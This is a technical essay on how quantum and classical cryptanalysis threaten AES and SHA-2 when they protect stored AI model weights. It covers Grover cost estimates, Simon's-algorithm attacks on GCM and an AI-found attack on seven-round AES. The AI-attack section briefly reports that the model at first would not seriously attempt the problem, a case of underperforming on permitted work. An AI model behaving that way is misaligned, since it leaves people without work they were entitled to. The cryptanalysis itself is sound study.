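NIST measures the cost of a quantum attack in gates, under its MAXDEPTH limit. Suppose a single machine would need G gates in total and a depth of F. If F exceeds the limit D, the attacker needs (F/D)² machines, because splitting a Grover search wastes work. Each machine then performs a fraction D/F of the G gates, so all of them together perform

G × F / D

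gates. A designer can therefore reduce the attack's cost by cutting either the number of gates or the depth.

NIST based its original figures on the circuits by Grassl and colleagues. According to Jang and colleagues, it later lowered them to match the 2019 circuits:

| | AES-128 | AES-192 | AES-256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original quantum gates | 2^170/MAXDEPTH | 2^233/MAXDEPTH | 2^298/MAXDEPTH |
| Revised quantum gates | 2^157/MAXDEPTH | 2^221/MAXDEPTH | 2^285/MAXDEPTH |
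| Revised, MAXDEPTH 2^40 | 2^117 | 2^181 | 2^245 |
| Revised, MAXDEPTH 2^64 | 2^93 | 2^157 | 2^221 |
| Revised, MAXDEPTH 2^96 | about 2^82 | 2^125 | 2^189 |
| Ordinary search, ordinary gates | 2^143 | 2^207 | 2^272 |

The AES-128 figure for a MAXDEPTH of 2^96 doesn't follow the formula, which would give 2^61 gates. One machine can finish the whole search within that limit, but by Jang and colleagues' count it still has to perform about 2^82 gates. NIST warned that its formula might understate the security of AES when MAXDEPTH is very large.

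The revised figures were calculated from the circuits with the Q# fault, so they were too low for the designs available then. Jang and colleagues have since come very close to those figures with working circuits. Their numerators are 2^156.3 for AES-128, 2^221.6 for AES-192 and 2^286.1 for AES-256.

The quantum figures in the table are all lower than the ordinary ones, but a quantum gate costs far more than an ordinary gate. NIST suggested that on the machines then envisaged it could cost billions or trillions of times as much, or roughly 2^30 to 2^40. With MAXDEPTH at 2^40, attacking AES-128 would then cost as much as at least 2^147 ordinary gates, more than the 2^143 of an ordinary search. With MAXDEPTH at 2^64, the equivalent is 2^123 to 2^133 ordinary gates, which gives the quantum attacker a clear advantage. NIST's view that Grover's algorithm may give little or no advantage against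 AES therefore holds for slow quantum machines but is doubtful for fast ones.

Perlner (2020), in *Update on category 1 security*, used the price of bitcoin-mining equipment to estimate for NIST that 2^143 ordinary gates would cost about $2^64 (18 billion billion dollars), mostly for energy. Solar panels covering the Earth's whole surface would take about 500 years to collect that much energy. Perlner thought an attack at this level was 6 to 10 orders of magnitude beyond what a nation state could do, so a quantum attack on AES-128 would have to be at least a million times cheaper than this to become a concern.

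### Valsorda's calculation and its extension to AES-256

Valsorda reached his figure of 140 trillion (2^47) machines for AES-128 by assuming one-microsecond T gates, a ten-year attack and a depth of 232 T gates per round. The circuit, from the revised version of Liao and Luo's paper, is 724 logical qubits wide. Each machine runs about 2^48 gates in sequence, so the total depth times width of the attack is 2^48 × 724 × 2^47, or about 2^104.5.

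Valsorda gives no figure for AES-256, but the same method extends to it. Liao and Luo's revised abstract mentions such an estimate only for the AES-128 search circuit, so the AES-256 depth has to be scaled up from that. AES-256 has 14 rounds and AES-128 has 10, which suggests a depth of about 325 for AES-256. Jang and colleagues' Toffoli depths for the two ciphers, 56 and 40, have the same ratio. With that depth, Liao and Luo's totals for encryption imply a width of about 890 qubits.

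| | AES-128 (Valsorda) | AES-256 (extension) |
|---|---|---|
| Gates in sequence in ten years | 2^48 | 2^48 |
| Depth of one round | 232 | about 325 |
| Rounds per machine | 1.2 trillion | 870 billion |
| Keys searched per machine | 2^81 | 2^80 |
| Machines needed | 2^47 | about 2^176 |
| Depth × width for the whole attack | 2^104.5 | about 2^234 |

The Earth contains about 1.3 × 10^50 atoms. The attack on AES-256 would need about 10^53 machines, several hundred for every atom.

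A published AES-256 circuit would require even more machines. Jang and colleagues report a depth of 2^138.5 for a search on a single machine, counting every gate and not only the T gates. If every gate took a microsecond, the attacker would need (2^138.5/2^48)², or about 2^181, machines to keep the depth on each one to 2^48. The same calculation for AES-128 gives 2^52 machines.

Valsorda chose Liao and Luo's circuit, which may not be the best one for an attacker. Liao and Luo minimised depth times width, but Jaques pointed out that designers should minimise depth squared times width, because the number of machines grows with the square of the depth. A shallower and wider circuit would need fewer machines, though each would be larger. Jaques used a circuit by Jang's team for this reason and still reached nearly the same conclusion as Valsorda.

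### Comparison with breaking an elliptic curve

Valsorda compares this attack with a 2026 estimate by Babbush and colleagues for breaking a 256-bit elliptic curve with Shor's algorithm. Their attack takes about 70 million gates. If the gates ran one after another at 10 microseconds each, ten times slower than Valsorda allows for AES, it would finish in about 12 minutes. A single machine of that speed would need about a billion years to find an AES-128 key.

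Dividing 2^104.5 by 70 million, Valsorda concludes that AES-128 is about 2^78.5 times as hard to break. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the AES figure is depth times width and the elliptic-curve figure is a number of gates. It is fairer to count gates for both. The 2^47 machines would together run about 2^87 rounds of roughly 54,900 T gates each, or about 2^103 T gates in total, which lowers the ratio to about 2^77. If each gate in the elliptic-curve estimate is a Toffoli gate equivalent to seven T gates, the ratio falls to about 2^74.

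These corrections hardly affect his point. Even with unlimited time and a single machine, which avoids the waste from splitting the search, an attacker would need about 2^53 times as many gates to break AES-128 as to break the elliptic curve.

### Error correction

The figures so far are for logical qubits and logical gates. Valsorda's estimate assumes that error correction works at scale, and Kotukh's model leaves out the overhead of error correction. Each of the 140 trillion machines would have to keep 724 logical qubits free of errors for 2^48 steps, so the error rate per logical qubit per step would have to be below about 1/(724 × 2^48), or one in 2 × 10^17.

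Together the machines would hold about 10^17 logical qubits. If each took 1,000 physical qubits, a common working assumption, the attacker would need about 10^20 physical qubits. At Jaques's figure of 2^16 physical operations per logical qubit per step, the search would take a total of about 2^120 operations for AES-128 and 2^250 for AES-256.

Better error correction would lower these totals, and Valsorda notes that both error correction and the circuits for Shor's algorithm have been improving drastically. But such improvements can't reduce the number of logical rounds, and his estimate of the number of machines already assumes that a T gate takes no more than one microsecond, even with error correction.

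### Energy

An ordinary key search uses energy for every guess. Resetting one bit at temperature T takes at least k_B T ln 2, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. At one bit reset per guess, 2^128 guesses take at least about 10^18 joules.

Quantum gates are reversible, so this limit doesn't apply to them. To find an n-bit key in time t, the ideal machine that Riedinger designed needs an energy of about

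(π/2) × ħ × 2^(n/2) / t,

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 10^−34 joule-seconds. If the search takes ten years, the formula gives about 10^−23 joules for AES-128 and 0.0002 joules for AES-256, both negligible amounts.

A machine that corrects errors does have to reset bits. Riedinger's appendix adds a term for this, at least one reset for each corrected error, but he sets it to zero because no law of physics fixes a minimum error rate. If the term is restored and one in every thousand physical operations goes wrong, the attack on AES-128 needs at least 5 × 10^12 joules at room temperature, or about 17 kilowatts for ten years. The attack on AES-256 needs at least 4 × 10^51 joules, which is more than 50 million times the energy that Riedinger estimates the sun will radiate in the rest of its life (about 8 × 10^43 joules).

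These are theoretical minimums, and real machines would use far more. If each of Valsorda's 140 trillion machines drew only one watt, extremely little for a quantum computer with 724 logical qubits, together they would draw 140 terawatts, about seven times the world's present energy use.

### Changing the assumptions

Most of these assumptions are guesses about hardware that doesn't exist. The table gives the approximate number of machines needed under different assumptions, to show how far the guesses can be wrong before the conclusion changes. Unless otherwise noted, the figures are for one-microsecond gates, a ten-year attack and the T-gate depths above (278 for AES-192, scaled in the same way).

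| Assumption | AES-128 | AES-192 | AES-256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 10^14 | 4 × 10^33 | 10^53 |
| Every gate counted, with Jang and colleagues' circuits | 4 × 10^15 | 10^35 | 3 × 10^54 |
| Gates ten times slower | 10^16 | 4 × 10^35 | 10^55 |
| Circuit ten times shallower | 10^12 | 4 × 10^31 | 10^51 |
| Gates a thousand times faster | 10^8 | 4 × 10^27 | 10^47 |
| Gates a thousand times faster, circuit ten times shallower, attack lasting a century | 14,000 | 4 × 10^23 | 10^43 |

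AES-128 withstands any one of these changes. Even with a circuit ten times shallower, which is shallower than the ten AES rounds seem to allow, the attacker would still need more than a trillion machines. Only the last row requires a number of machines that a government might build, and that government would still have to wait a century for the key.

The price of quantum gates matters as well as their speed. NIST advised designers to consider that the price gap between quantum and ordinary gates might narrow or disappear, especially for methods that claim very high security. In Valsorda's scenario, NIST's revised formula gives 2^109 quantum gates for AES-128. If a physical quantum operation costs the same as an ordinary gate, Jaques's figure implies that each of these quantum gates costs as much as 2^16 ordinary gates, so the attack costs as much as 2^125 ordinary gates. That is about 260,000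 times cheaper than an ordinary search, but Perlner's estimate requires a factor of at least a million. With MAXDEPTH at 2^64, the attack is about 17 billion times cheaper than an ordinary search, and AES-128 could then be within a nation state's reach.

So the claim that AES-128 is safe depends on quantum computers staying either slow or expensive. They seem very likely to stay both for decades, and the claim would fail only if they became both much faster and much cheaper.

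A quantum computer limited to 2^40 gates in sequence would add little, even for a thief who has already learned something about the key. Kotukh calculates that one such machine can search about 2^58.6 candidates before the search has to be split across several machines. Well-resourced attackers can already try about 2^60 with ordinary computers.

AES-192 and AES-256 remain secure in every row of the table, and they would remain so even if quantum gates were as easy to run as ordinary ones. With MAXDEPTH at 2^64, an attack on AES-192 would take 2^157 gates, about 16,000 times as many as an ordinary search for an AES-128 key, and an attack on AES-256 would take 2^221. Even in the last row, finding one AES-256 key would take so many quantum computers that building them from the whole Earth would leave only about 14 million atoms for each.

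## Whether an attack better than brute force exists

The estimates so far assume that an attacker can do no better than test keys. But the design of AES is public, and someone who found a weakness in it could skip most of that work. Of the quantum methods that might provide a shortcut, Simon's algorithm has broken the most symmetric designs. It is a forerunner of Shor's algorithm and also finds hidden periods.

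### How a hidden period breaks a cipher

Suppose a function f takes n-bit strings, and a secret string s satisfies f(x ⊕ s) = f(x) for every x. To find s, an ordinary computer has to look for two inputs with the same output, which takes about 2^(n/2) evaluations of f. Simon's algorithm needs only on the order of n evaluations.

The Even-Mansour cipher is a simple design with exactly this weakness. It uses a public permutation P, a fixed scrambling of blocks that anyone can compute, and two secret keys:

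E(x) = P(x ⊕ k₁) ⊕ k₂.

Kaplan, Leurent and colleagues (2016), in *Breaking Symmetric Cryptosystems using Quantum Period Finding*, explain an attack that Kuwakado and Morii had discovered. The attacker XORs the cipher's output with the output of P alone:

f(x) = E(x) ⊕ P(x) = P(x ⊕ k₁) ⊕ P(x) ⊕ k₂.

Replacing x with x ⊕ k₁ only swaps the two P terms, so f stays the same and k₁ is its hidden period. Here is a three-bit version with k₁ = 101 and k₂ = 011:

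| x | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(x) | 110 | 011 | 101 | 000 | 111 | 100 | 001 | 010 |
| E(x) | 111 | 100 | 001 | 010 | 000 | 101 | 011 | 110 |
| f(x) | 001 | 111 | 100 | 010 | 111 | 001 | 010 | 100 |

Every value in the last row appears twice, at inputs that differ by 101. A quantum computer finds that difference as follows:

1. It puts x into an equal superposition of all eight inputs and computes f(x) in a second group of qubits.
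2. It measures the second group. If the result is 111, only the inputs 001 and 100 remain in the first group.
3. It applies a Hadamard transform, which spreads these two inputs over all strings y. The amplitudes cancel wherever y and k₁ have an odd number of 1s in the same positions.
4. It measures the first group, which gives 000, 010, 101 or 111.

Each reading except 000 gives an equation for k₁. A reading of 010 means the middle bit of k₁ is 0, and 111 means its three bits XOR to 0, so the first and last bits are equal. The only nonzero string that fits both is 101. One ordinary encryption then gives k₂, because E(000) ⊕ P(101) = 111 ⊕ 100 = 011.

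A real cipher also produces some matching outputs by accident. Kaplan and colleagues proved that the algorithm still works if these matches are not too common. For a 128-bit block, their bound implies that 768 quantum queries are enough, compared with about 2^64 ordinary ones.

### GCM's authentication tag

Kaplan and colleagues used the same method against several common modes of operation, including GCM. Besides the encrypted file, GCM can authenticate data that it leaves readable, such as a file header. It multiplies the blocks by powers of a secret value H, which is the AES encryption of an all-zero block. For two readable blocks and an empty message, leaving out a block that records the length, the tag is

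m₁·H² ⊕ m₂·H ⊕ (a mask that depends on the nonce).

The attacker picks two values, α₀ and α₁, for the first block and uses one extra bit to select between them. Switching values changes the tag by (α₀ ⊕ α₁)·H², and XORing (α₀ ⊕ α₁)·H into the second block cancels this change. The tag therefore has a hidden period, from which the attacker can compute H. Using a new nonce for each query doesn't prevent this, because every run still gives an equation for the same period.

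With H, the attacker can alter a message without invalidating its tag. For example, the tag of (m₁, m₂) is also valid for (m₁ ⊕ 1, m₂ ⊕ H). That would defeat the check that stops a device from loading tampered weights, but it wouldn't decrypt anything. H is one AES output, and recovering the AES key from it is the original key-search problem. Kaplan and colleagues also cite a proof that counter mode, which GCM uses for encryption, remains secure against this kind of attacker.

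### Why a thief cannot run these attacks

Both attacks need superposition queries, which means the victim's device has to accept a superposition of inputs, process all of them under the secret key, and return the results in superposition. Kaplan and colleagues describe this as a "much stronger model" than one in which the attacker simply owns a quantum computer.

Someone who has stolen an encrypted weight file can't make the quantum queries that Simon's attack requires. The function being queried contains the secret key, so the thief would have to know the key already to build the circuit. The file holds only one ciphertext block for each counter value and provides no way to encrypt other blocks. Grover's search takes the candidate key as an input instead, so the thief can build the whole circuit from the public AES standard and a few blocks whose plaintext is known.

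Access to a running key-management service wouldn't change this, because its processors read each request as ordinary bits, so a quantum input would lose its superposition on arrival. Kaplan and colleagues warn that this protection may need careful engineering once the devices are quantum, and they prefer protocols that withstand superposition queries anyway.

The one exception is white-box encryption, which hides a key inside a program so that users can run the cipher without seeing the key. Bonnetain, Schrottenloher and Sibleyras (2021), in *Beyond quadratic speedups in quantum attacks on symmetric schemes*, point out that an attacker who holds such a program can run it on a quantum computer and make the queries locally. This could expose a developer who ships encrypted weights to customers' devices with the key hidden in the software. Even then, the attacker would need a hidden period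 that reveals the AES key, and the one in GCM reveals only H.

### Simon's algorithm with ordinary data

For several years it seemed that Simon's algorithm would matter only if victims used quantum devices. Bonnetain, Hosoyamada and colleagues (2020), in *Quantum Attacks without Superposition Queries*, then found an "offline" version that works with ordinary ciphertexts. Against Even-Mansour it goes like this:

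1. The attacker collects the encryptions of all blocks whose last two-thirds are zeros, which makes 2^(n/3) blocks.
2. A quantum computer loads these results into a superposition.
3. It runs Grover's algorithm on the last two-thirds of k₁. For each guess, it uses Simon's method to check whether the stored data, combined with P, has a period. Only the right guess produces one.

The search takes about 2^(n/3) rounds. With 128-bit blocks, the attacker needs about 2^43 encryptions (about 110 terabytes of data) and about as many rounds, each of which includes solving a set of linear equations. An ordinary attack with the same data takes about 2^85 steps.

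An attack better than brute force is a real threat to some designs. Chaskey is an authentication function for small devices with a 128-bit key. Bonnetain and colleagues estimate that their attack would recover the key with roughly 2^59 quantum gates, using no more data than Chaskey's specification allows. A Grover search for an AES-128 key takes at least 2^82 gates.

The attack on Even-Mansour works only if the attacker can compute everything between the first and last key XORs, which in Even-Mansour is the public permutation P. AES-128 also XORs a key into the data at the start and at the end, but it adds nine more secret round keys in between. Kaplan and colleagues showed that Simon's algorithm can break a cipher with any number of rounds if each round is identical and uses the same key, but AES expands its key into a different one for each round. *Quantum Cryptanalysis on Two Feistel-Type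 Constructions* (2026) deals with Feistel ciphers, which in their basic form change only half of the block in each round, whereas AES changes the whole block.

The offline attack works only where a superposition attack exists, as its inventors acknowledge, and cryptographers know of none that recovers a single secret AES key. The method does apply to the masks that XTS adds around AES. But to recover an AES-256 key from XTS, the attacker would need the encryptions of all 2^128 possible blocks at one position on the disk, and a stolen disk holds only one of them. Even with all of them, the search would take about 2^128 rounds, as many as a Grover search for the AES-256 key alone.

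One version would break AES itself if the victim used related keys. The function

f(x) = AES_{K⊕x}(m) ⊕ AES_x(m)

has the period K, whatever the cipher. An attacker could exploit this if the victim encrypted the same block m under many keys that differ from K in known ways. A careless developer could create that situation by making each file's data key from a master key XORed with the file's number. With a million files and the same first nonce in each, the offline method would cut an AES-128 search from about 2^64 rounds to about 2^54, although each round would take longer. Drawing every data key at random, as CryptoTensors does, removes the relationship.

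### A speed-up greater than Grover's

The usual advice to double key lengths assumes that no quantum attack on symmetric encryption gains more than a square root. Bonnetain, Schrottenloher and Sibleyras found an exception that works with ordinary data. Their target was the 2XOR-Cascade, a way of strengthening a cipher by using it twice:

E_k′(E_k(m ⊕ z) ⊕ z),

where k′ comes from k by a public rule and z is an extra key. With AES-256 inside, an ordinary attack takes at least about 2^320 steps. Taking the square root would give 2^160 for a quantum computer, but the new attack needs only about 2^128.

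That disproves the general rule, but it does not weaken AES itself. A Grover search for a plain AES-256 key also takes about 2^128 rounds, so the attack only removes the benefit of the wrapping. A developer who wrapped AES-256 this way for extra quantum protection would get almost none. The attack also requires the encryption of all 2^128 possible blocks. The same paper proves that attacks combining only quantum searches never gain more than a square-root speedup, so a larger speedup has to exploit some structure in the target.

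### Quantum versions of ordinary attacks

Cryptographers judge how close a cipher is to failing by attacking versions with fewer rounds. Bonnetain, Naya-Plasencia and Schrottenloher (2019), in *Quantum Security Analysis of AES*, took the best ordinary attacks on shortened AES and tried to speed them up with a quantum computer:

| | Rounds in the full cipher | Ordinary attacks, as listed in 2019 | Quantum attacks |
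|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128 | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| AES-256 | 14 | 9 | 8 |

Quantum attacks reach fewer rounds than classical ones because an attack counts only if it beats the best general method, and Grover's algorithm is much faster than classical brute force. A quantum attack on AES-128 has to take fewer than about 2^64 steps, instead of 2^128. The seven-round attacks in the 2019 list need at least 2^97 chosen plaintexts, which are blocks that the victim encrypts at the attacker's request. A quantum computer can't do the victim's encryption, so collecting the data would take longer than a complete Grover search.

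The six-round attack on AES-128 is a quantum form of the square attack. The victim encrypts groups of 256 blocks in which one byte takes every possible value and the others stay fixed. After three rounds, the XOR of all 256 results is zero in every byte, whatever the key. The attacker guesses parts of the outer round keys, works back from the ciphertexts and rejects any guess that doesn't give zero. This takes about 2^35 chosen blocks and the equivalent of 2^44 byte substitutions, compared with 2^72 for a Grover search on the same six rounds. But it also needs a large quantum memory readable in superposition, which no one has built.

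The eight-round attack on AES-256 avoids that kind of memory. It beats Grover's algorithm only because the researchers reversed the usual order of the steps. They also tried several times to speed up another leading method, the impossible differential attack, but got no useful result. They concluded that AES has "a bigger security margin" against quantum attackers than against ordinary ones. That is encouraging, but they presented the work as a starting point, and failing to speed up known attacks is little evidence about unknown ones.

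### AES as a system of equations

Another proposal is to write AES as equations and have a quantum computer solve them. The byte substitution in AES replaces a byte t with its inverse u in a finite field and then applies a simple linear map. For any nonzero t, t·u = 1, which gives several quadratic equations in the bits of t and u. The equations for all 200 substitutions in AES-128 form a system with more than a thousand unknown bits. Its solution contains the key, but ordinary methods can't solve it.

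In 2017 Yu-Ao Chen and Xiao-Shan Gao suggested treating each product of unknowns as a new unknown. This turns the quadratic system into an enormous linear one, and a quantum algorithm can handle some linear systems of that size very quickly. The running time depends on the system's condition number, which measures how much a small error in the equations can change the solution. If the condition number of the AES system were small, this attack would seriously threaten the cipher.

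Jintai Ding, Vlad Gheorghiu and colleagues later proved that the condition number of the linear system grows exponentially with the number of 1s in the solution. The approach could still be useful for problems whose solutions consist almost entirely of 0s. In the AES system, however, about half of the unknown bits should be 1, which makes hundreds of 1s, so Grover's algorithm would be far faster. The proof covers only this way of converting the equations, and someone could still propose a better one.

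### The AI attack on seven rounds

In July 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a faster attack on seven-round AES-128. Nasr and Carlini, in *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*, compare it with an attack from 2013:

| | 2013 attack | Claude's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen plaintexts | 2^105 | 2^105 |
| Time, in AES encryptions | 2^99 | 2^89.3 to 2^91.4 |

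Both attacks use a property of four AES rounds. If an attacker encrypts 256 blocks that differ only in the first byte and records one byte of each result, 25 bytes inside the cipher determine the whole sequence. At most 2^200 of the 2^2048 sequences of 256 bytes can therefore occur. Later refinements reduced this to a table of about 2^88 entries. The attacker guesses enough key bytes to strip the outer rounds from real ciphertexts and looks for the resulting sequence in the table.

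One of the guessed bytes combines with the data immediately after a substitution. Claude devised a fingerprint of the sequence that is the same for all 256 values of this byte, so the attacker no longer has to guess it. XORing two of the observed values cancels the unknown byte. Since the substitution uses inverses, a little algebra then gives

g = s²/d ⊕ s,

where the attacker can calculate g from the ciphertexts and d when building the table. Only s is unknown. XORing two values of g removes the s at the end, and taking ratios of certain sums of powers removes the s². For each candidate pair of messages, the number of guesses falls from 2^24 to 2^16.

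Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) puts the total gain at 200 to 800 times, depending on how running time is measured. But the 2019 analysis by Bonnetain and colleagues lists a seven-round attack that uses the same data and about 2^95 further steps. Claude's attack would be about 12 to 50 times faster than that one, if both papers count steps the same way.

Neither figure makes much difference to the attack as a whole. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026) notes that data is still the largest requirement, since the victim has to perform 2^105 encryptions. That many blocks would fill about 3 × 10^20 weight files of two terabytes each, and the attacker would have to choose their contents.

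No one can run the full attack on seven-round AES-128, but the researchers recovered all 50 planted keys in tests that skipped the two parts too large to run. They also ran the entire attack on a toy cipher with a 24-bit key. A computer-checked proof covers the attack's central identity. Claude took about a week and roughly $100,000 of computing to find and refine the attack. Two researchers spent nearly a month convincing themselves that it was correct. In the first runs, Claude would not seriously attempt the problem because so many people had already studied AES.

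According to Nasr and Carlini, the best single-key attacks on the full cipher beat brute force by only about two bits. These attacks use bicliques to avoid some of the repeated work in testing every key. Bonnetain and colleagues doubted that a Grover search could make similar savings. Nasr and Carlini also mention that later researchers extended attacks like the 2013 one to more rounds of AES-192 and AES-256.

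### Whether AI is likely to break AES

Jean-Philippe Aumasson, who helped design the hash function BLAKE3, is confident that language models won't break any established symmetric method (*LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, 2026). He considers Claude's failure to find a stronger attack on AES perhaps more significant than the attack it did find.

Aumasson's main reason is that symmetric ciphers have no mathematical structure to reason about. A public-key method rests on a clean mathematical problem, which an attacker may be able to restate in an easier form. The designer of a symmetric cipher tries to remove any structure of this kind. Aumasson adds that nearly all known attacks track how differences between inputs spread through a cipher, and that people have explored this approach very thoroughly. This approach also depends partly on experiments, which he expects to make the task harder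 for a language model.

I would expect this to hold better for BLAKE3 than for AES.

The AES substitution has a compact algebraic description, and Claude's attack depends on it. BLAKE3 mixes additions, rotations and XORs, and the combination has no simple algebraic description.

But a lack of tidy structure does not fully protect a cipher either. LEA, a cipher for low-power devices, uses the same three operations as BLAKE3. The best earlier attack on 13 of its 24 rounds needed 2^98 pairs of plaintexts and 2^86 steps. Anthropic reports that Claude found one that needs fewer than 2^30 encrypted plaintexts and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. That is a far bigger improvement than the one against AES. A real break of LEA would have to cover the other 11 rounds too, and each additional round usually makes an attack much harder.

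The main argument against Aumasson is how quickly language models are improving. Anthropic says that within a year, they went from failing against the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that experts had missed for years. Language models have also settled well-known mathematical problems, such as the 1939 Jacobian conjecture. The theoretical lattice attack of November 2026 was another surprise, although *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that it needs far larger lattices than the standards use. The slow progress of human attacks on AES is therefore a less reliable guide to the next ten years than it was to the last twenty.

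However, a shortcut through all ten rounds of AES-128 may not exist, and AI makes finding one more likely only if it does. Nobody can prove whether one exists. The evidence suggests that a practical break is unlikely, though this is less certain than it was a few years ago.

A break in the academic sense could also leave stored weights safe. Cryptographers would call AES-128 broken if an attack took 2^120 steps and as many chosen plaintexts, but a thief could not use such an attack. A two-terabyte file has only about 2^37 blocks, and the thief can predict the contents of very few. GCM's counter supplies groups of 256 AES inputs that differ only in the last byte, the pattern the square attack starts from, but that attack fails well before the tenth round. To threaten the file, an attack derived from Claude's would have to get through three more rounds and use about 2^68 times less data. AES-256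 adds another four rounds, an advantage unrelated to Grover's algorithm.

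## What quantum search does to SHA-2 hashes

A server that loads a model needs the right file as well as the key to open it. Software usually checks the file with a hash function from the SHA-2 family, whose main members are SHA-256, SHA-384 and SHA-512. Hashing uses no key, so an attacker looks for inputs that fool the check:

- a preimage is any input that produces a given hash value;
- a second preimage is a different file with the same hash as a given file;
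- a collision is any two different files with the same hash, where the attacker may choose both.

Collisions are by far the easiest to find, because the attacker doesn't have to match anything fixed in advance.

### Which attack matters for weight files

| Use of the hash | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|
| Identifying a stored file, or checking a download for tampering | A second preimage, or a collision if the attacker supplied the original file |
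| Signing a file or its header | The same, because the signature covers only the hash |
| Committing to a model, so that an auditor can later confirm which one was tested | A collision, if the developer is the one cheating |
| Deriving one key from another | A preimage, namely the secret input |

Whether an attacker needs a second preimage or a collision depends on who made the file. Suppose a developer publishes a model's SHA-256 hash and users download the weights from another company's server. Someone who breaks into that server needs a second preimage, which is a different file that matches the existing hash. A contractor who prepares the file before the developer hashes it needs only a collision, because the contractor can make a harmless version and a tampered version with the same hash, submit the harmless one for testing, and swap them afterwards.

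A signature on the harmless version would also be valid for the tampered one. Electric Coin Company's *Lessons From The History Of Attacks On Secure Hash Functions* points out that public-key signatures also rely on a hash function, so they can fail even if their own mathematics holds.

Publishing the hash of secret weights doesn't reveal them. Countless two-terabyte files share any given 32-byte hash, so even a successful preimage attack would almost certainly produce a different file.

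### The cost of a quantum preimage attack

An ordinary computer needs about 2^256 guesses to find a SHA-256 preimage. Grover's algorithm needs about (π/4) × 2^128 iterations, the same number it needs to find an AES-256 key.

The size of the weight file hardly affects the search. SHA-256 processes a file in 64-byte blocks and carries a 256-bit state from each block to the next. An attacker can hash a tampered file almost to its end on an ordinary computer, then search for an ending that produces the expected hash. Changing the low-order bits of a few dozen weights gives enough possible endings, so the quantum circuit has to compute only the last block or two.

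Amy, Di Matteo and colleagues (2016) designed such a circuit in *Estimating the cost of generic quantum pre-image attacks on SHA-2 and SHA-3*. It uses 2,402 logical qubits, and computing SHA-256 once takes 70,400 T gates in sequence. Each Grover round computes SHA-256 twice. Another 3,600 logical qubits prepare the special states that T gates consume. The whole search takes about 2^153.8 cycles of error correction. Multiplying by the number of logical qubits gives 2^166.4, which is about 275 billion times the number of Grover rounds.

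The estimate rests on four assumptions:

- the machine uses the surface code for error correction;
- every logical qubit needs its own ordinary processor to track errors;
- that processor does a fixed amount of work in each cycle;
- a cycle of this work costs as much as computing one hash.

Amy and colleagues acknowledge that the last assumption is arbitrary, but it allows a direct comparison with an ordinary search. The quantum search has a total of 2^166, against 2^256 for the ordinary one, but a single machine would need about 10^32 years at their assumed 200 nanoseconds per cycle. Finishing in ten years would take about 2^207 machines, and because Grover's algorithm loses efficiency when the search is split, the total would rise to about 2^270. Under these assumptions, trying inputs on ordinary processors would take less work.

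Faster hardware would improve the attack but not make it practical. The 2016 design runs one layer of T gates every 106 microseconds, while Valsorda allowed one microsecond per layer for AES. At his speed, a ten-year attack would still need about 2^193 machines, roughly 190,000 times as many as the attack on AES-256. Some of that gap exists because the SHA-256 circuit is old, and designers have greatly shortened the AES circuits over the past decade. But even with a SHA-256 circuit a thousand times shallower, the attacker would need more machines than the Earth has atoms.

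Switching to the newer SHA-3 family would make little difference. Amy and colleagues' total for SHA3-256 is 2^166.5, with more qubits and fewer cycles.

A long file makes a second-preimage attack somewhat easier for an ordinary attacker. SHA-256 passes through about 2^35 intermediate states while hashing two terabytes. An attacker whose own data reaches any one of these states can append the rest of the genuine file and get the same hash, provided the total length matches. Known methods meet this length condition and reduce the attack to about 2^222 hashes, which is still infeasible.

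### Collisions on ordinary computers

Collisions are easier to find because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of files. With a 16-bit hash, which has 65,536 possible values, matching one particular file takes about 65,536 attempts. But 300 files form nearly 45,000 pairs, so there is about an even chance that two of them match. This is the birthday attack, and for an n-bit hash it takes about 2^(n/2) attempts.

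SHA-256 has 128 bits of security against collisions, even if the attacker has no quantum computer. Valsorda notes that in this case the security in bits "really is halved", and that this is why there is no SHA-128. According to *Quantum-Resistant Cryptography* (2021), the Bitcoin network computed about 2^92 SHA-256 hashes a year. At that rate, 2^128 hashes would take about 69 billion years.

The simplest birthday attack stores every hash, but attackers can avoid most of the memory and divide the work among many processors:

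1. Each processor hashes a random starting value, hashes the result, and continues in a chain.
2. When it reaches a value with a rare pattern, such as a long run of zeros, it sends that value and its starting point to a shared list. It then begins a new chain.
3. If two chains ever reach the same value, they stay together from then on and end at the same entry. Rerunning both chains reveals where they met, which is the collision.

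The contractor in the earlier example would modify the search so that each value in the chain determines which file to hash. One bit would select the harmless or the tampered model, and the rest would set the low-order digits of some weights. About half of all collisions would then pair a harmless file with a tampered one.

With S processors, the search takes about 2^128/S steps. TU Graz's *Generic Attacks* credits this linear speedup to van Oorschot and Wiener, who published the method in 1999.

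### The Brassard-Høyer-Tapp algorithm

In 1997 Gilles Brassard, Peter Høyer and Alain Tapp published *Quantum Algorithm for the Collision Problem*, which needs only about 2^(n/3) hash computations. For SHA-256 it works like this:

1. The attacker hashes about 2^85 inputs and stores the sorted results.
2. A quantum computer prepares a superposition of about 2^171 other inputs. At least one of them probably has the same hash as an entry in the table.
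3. Grover's algorithm searches for that input. The oracle hashes each candidate and checks whether the result is in the table.

The search in step 3 takes about √(2^171), or 2^85, rounds. No quantum method that treats the hash function as a black box can do much better. Bonnetain, Loyer and colleagues (2025) note that the known algorithms for finding one collision match the proven minimum number of hash computations.

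Claims that quantum computers reduce SHA-256 to 85 bits of collision security rely on the figure of 2^85, which doesn't account for the table. At 32 bytes per entry, the table would take up as much space as 780 trillion weight files of two terabytes each. It also couldn't be stored on ordinary disks, because the oracle has to look up every candidate in superposition. *How significant are the known collision and element distinctness quantum algorithms?* notes that the same amount of quantum hardware, divided into separate processors that each run a standard Grover search, would give exactly the same speed-up.

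### Pricing the memory

Bernstein (2009) argued in *Cost analysis of hash collisions* that the algorithm gives worse value for money than ordinary parallel search. An attacker who could afford 2^85 units of quantum memory could instead buy 2^85 ordinary processors. Together they would find a collision after about 2^43 hashes each, compared with 2^85 rounds on the quantum computer.

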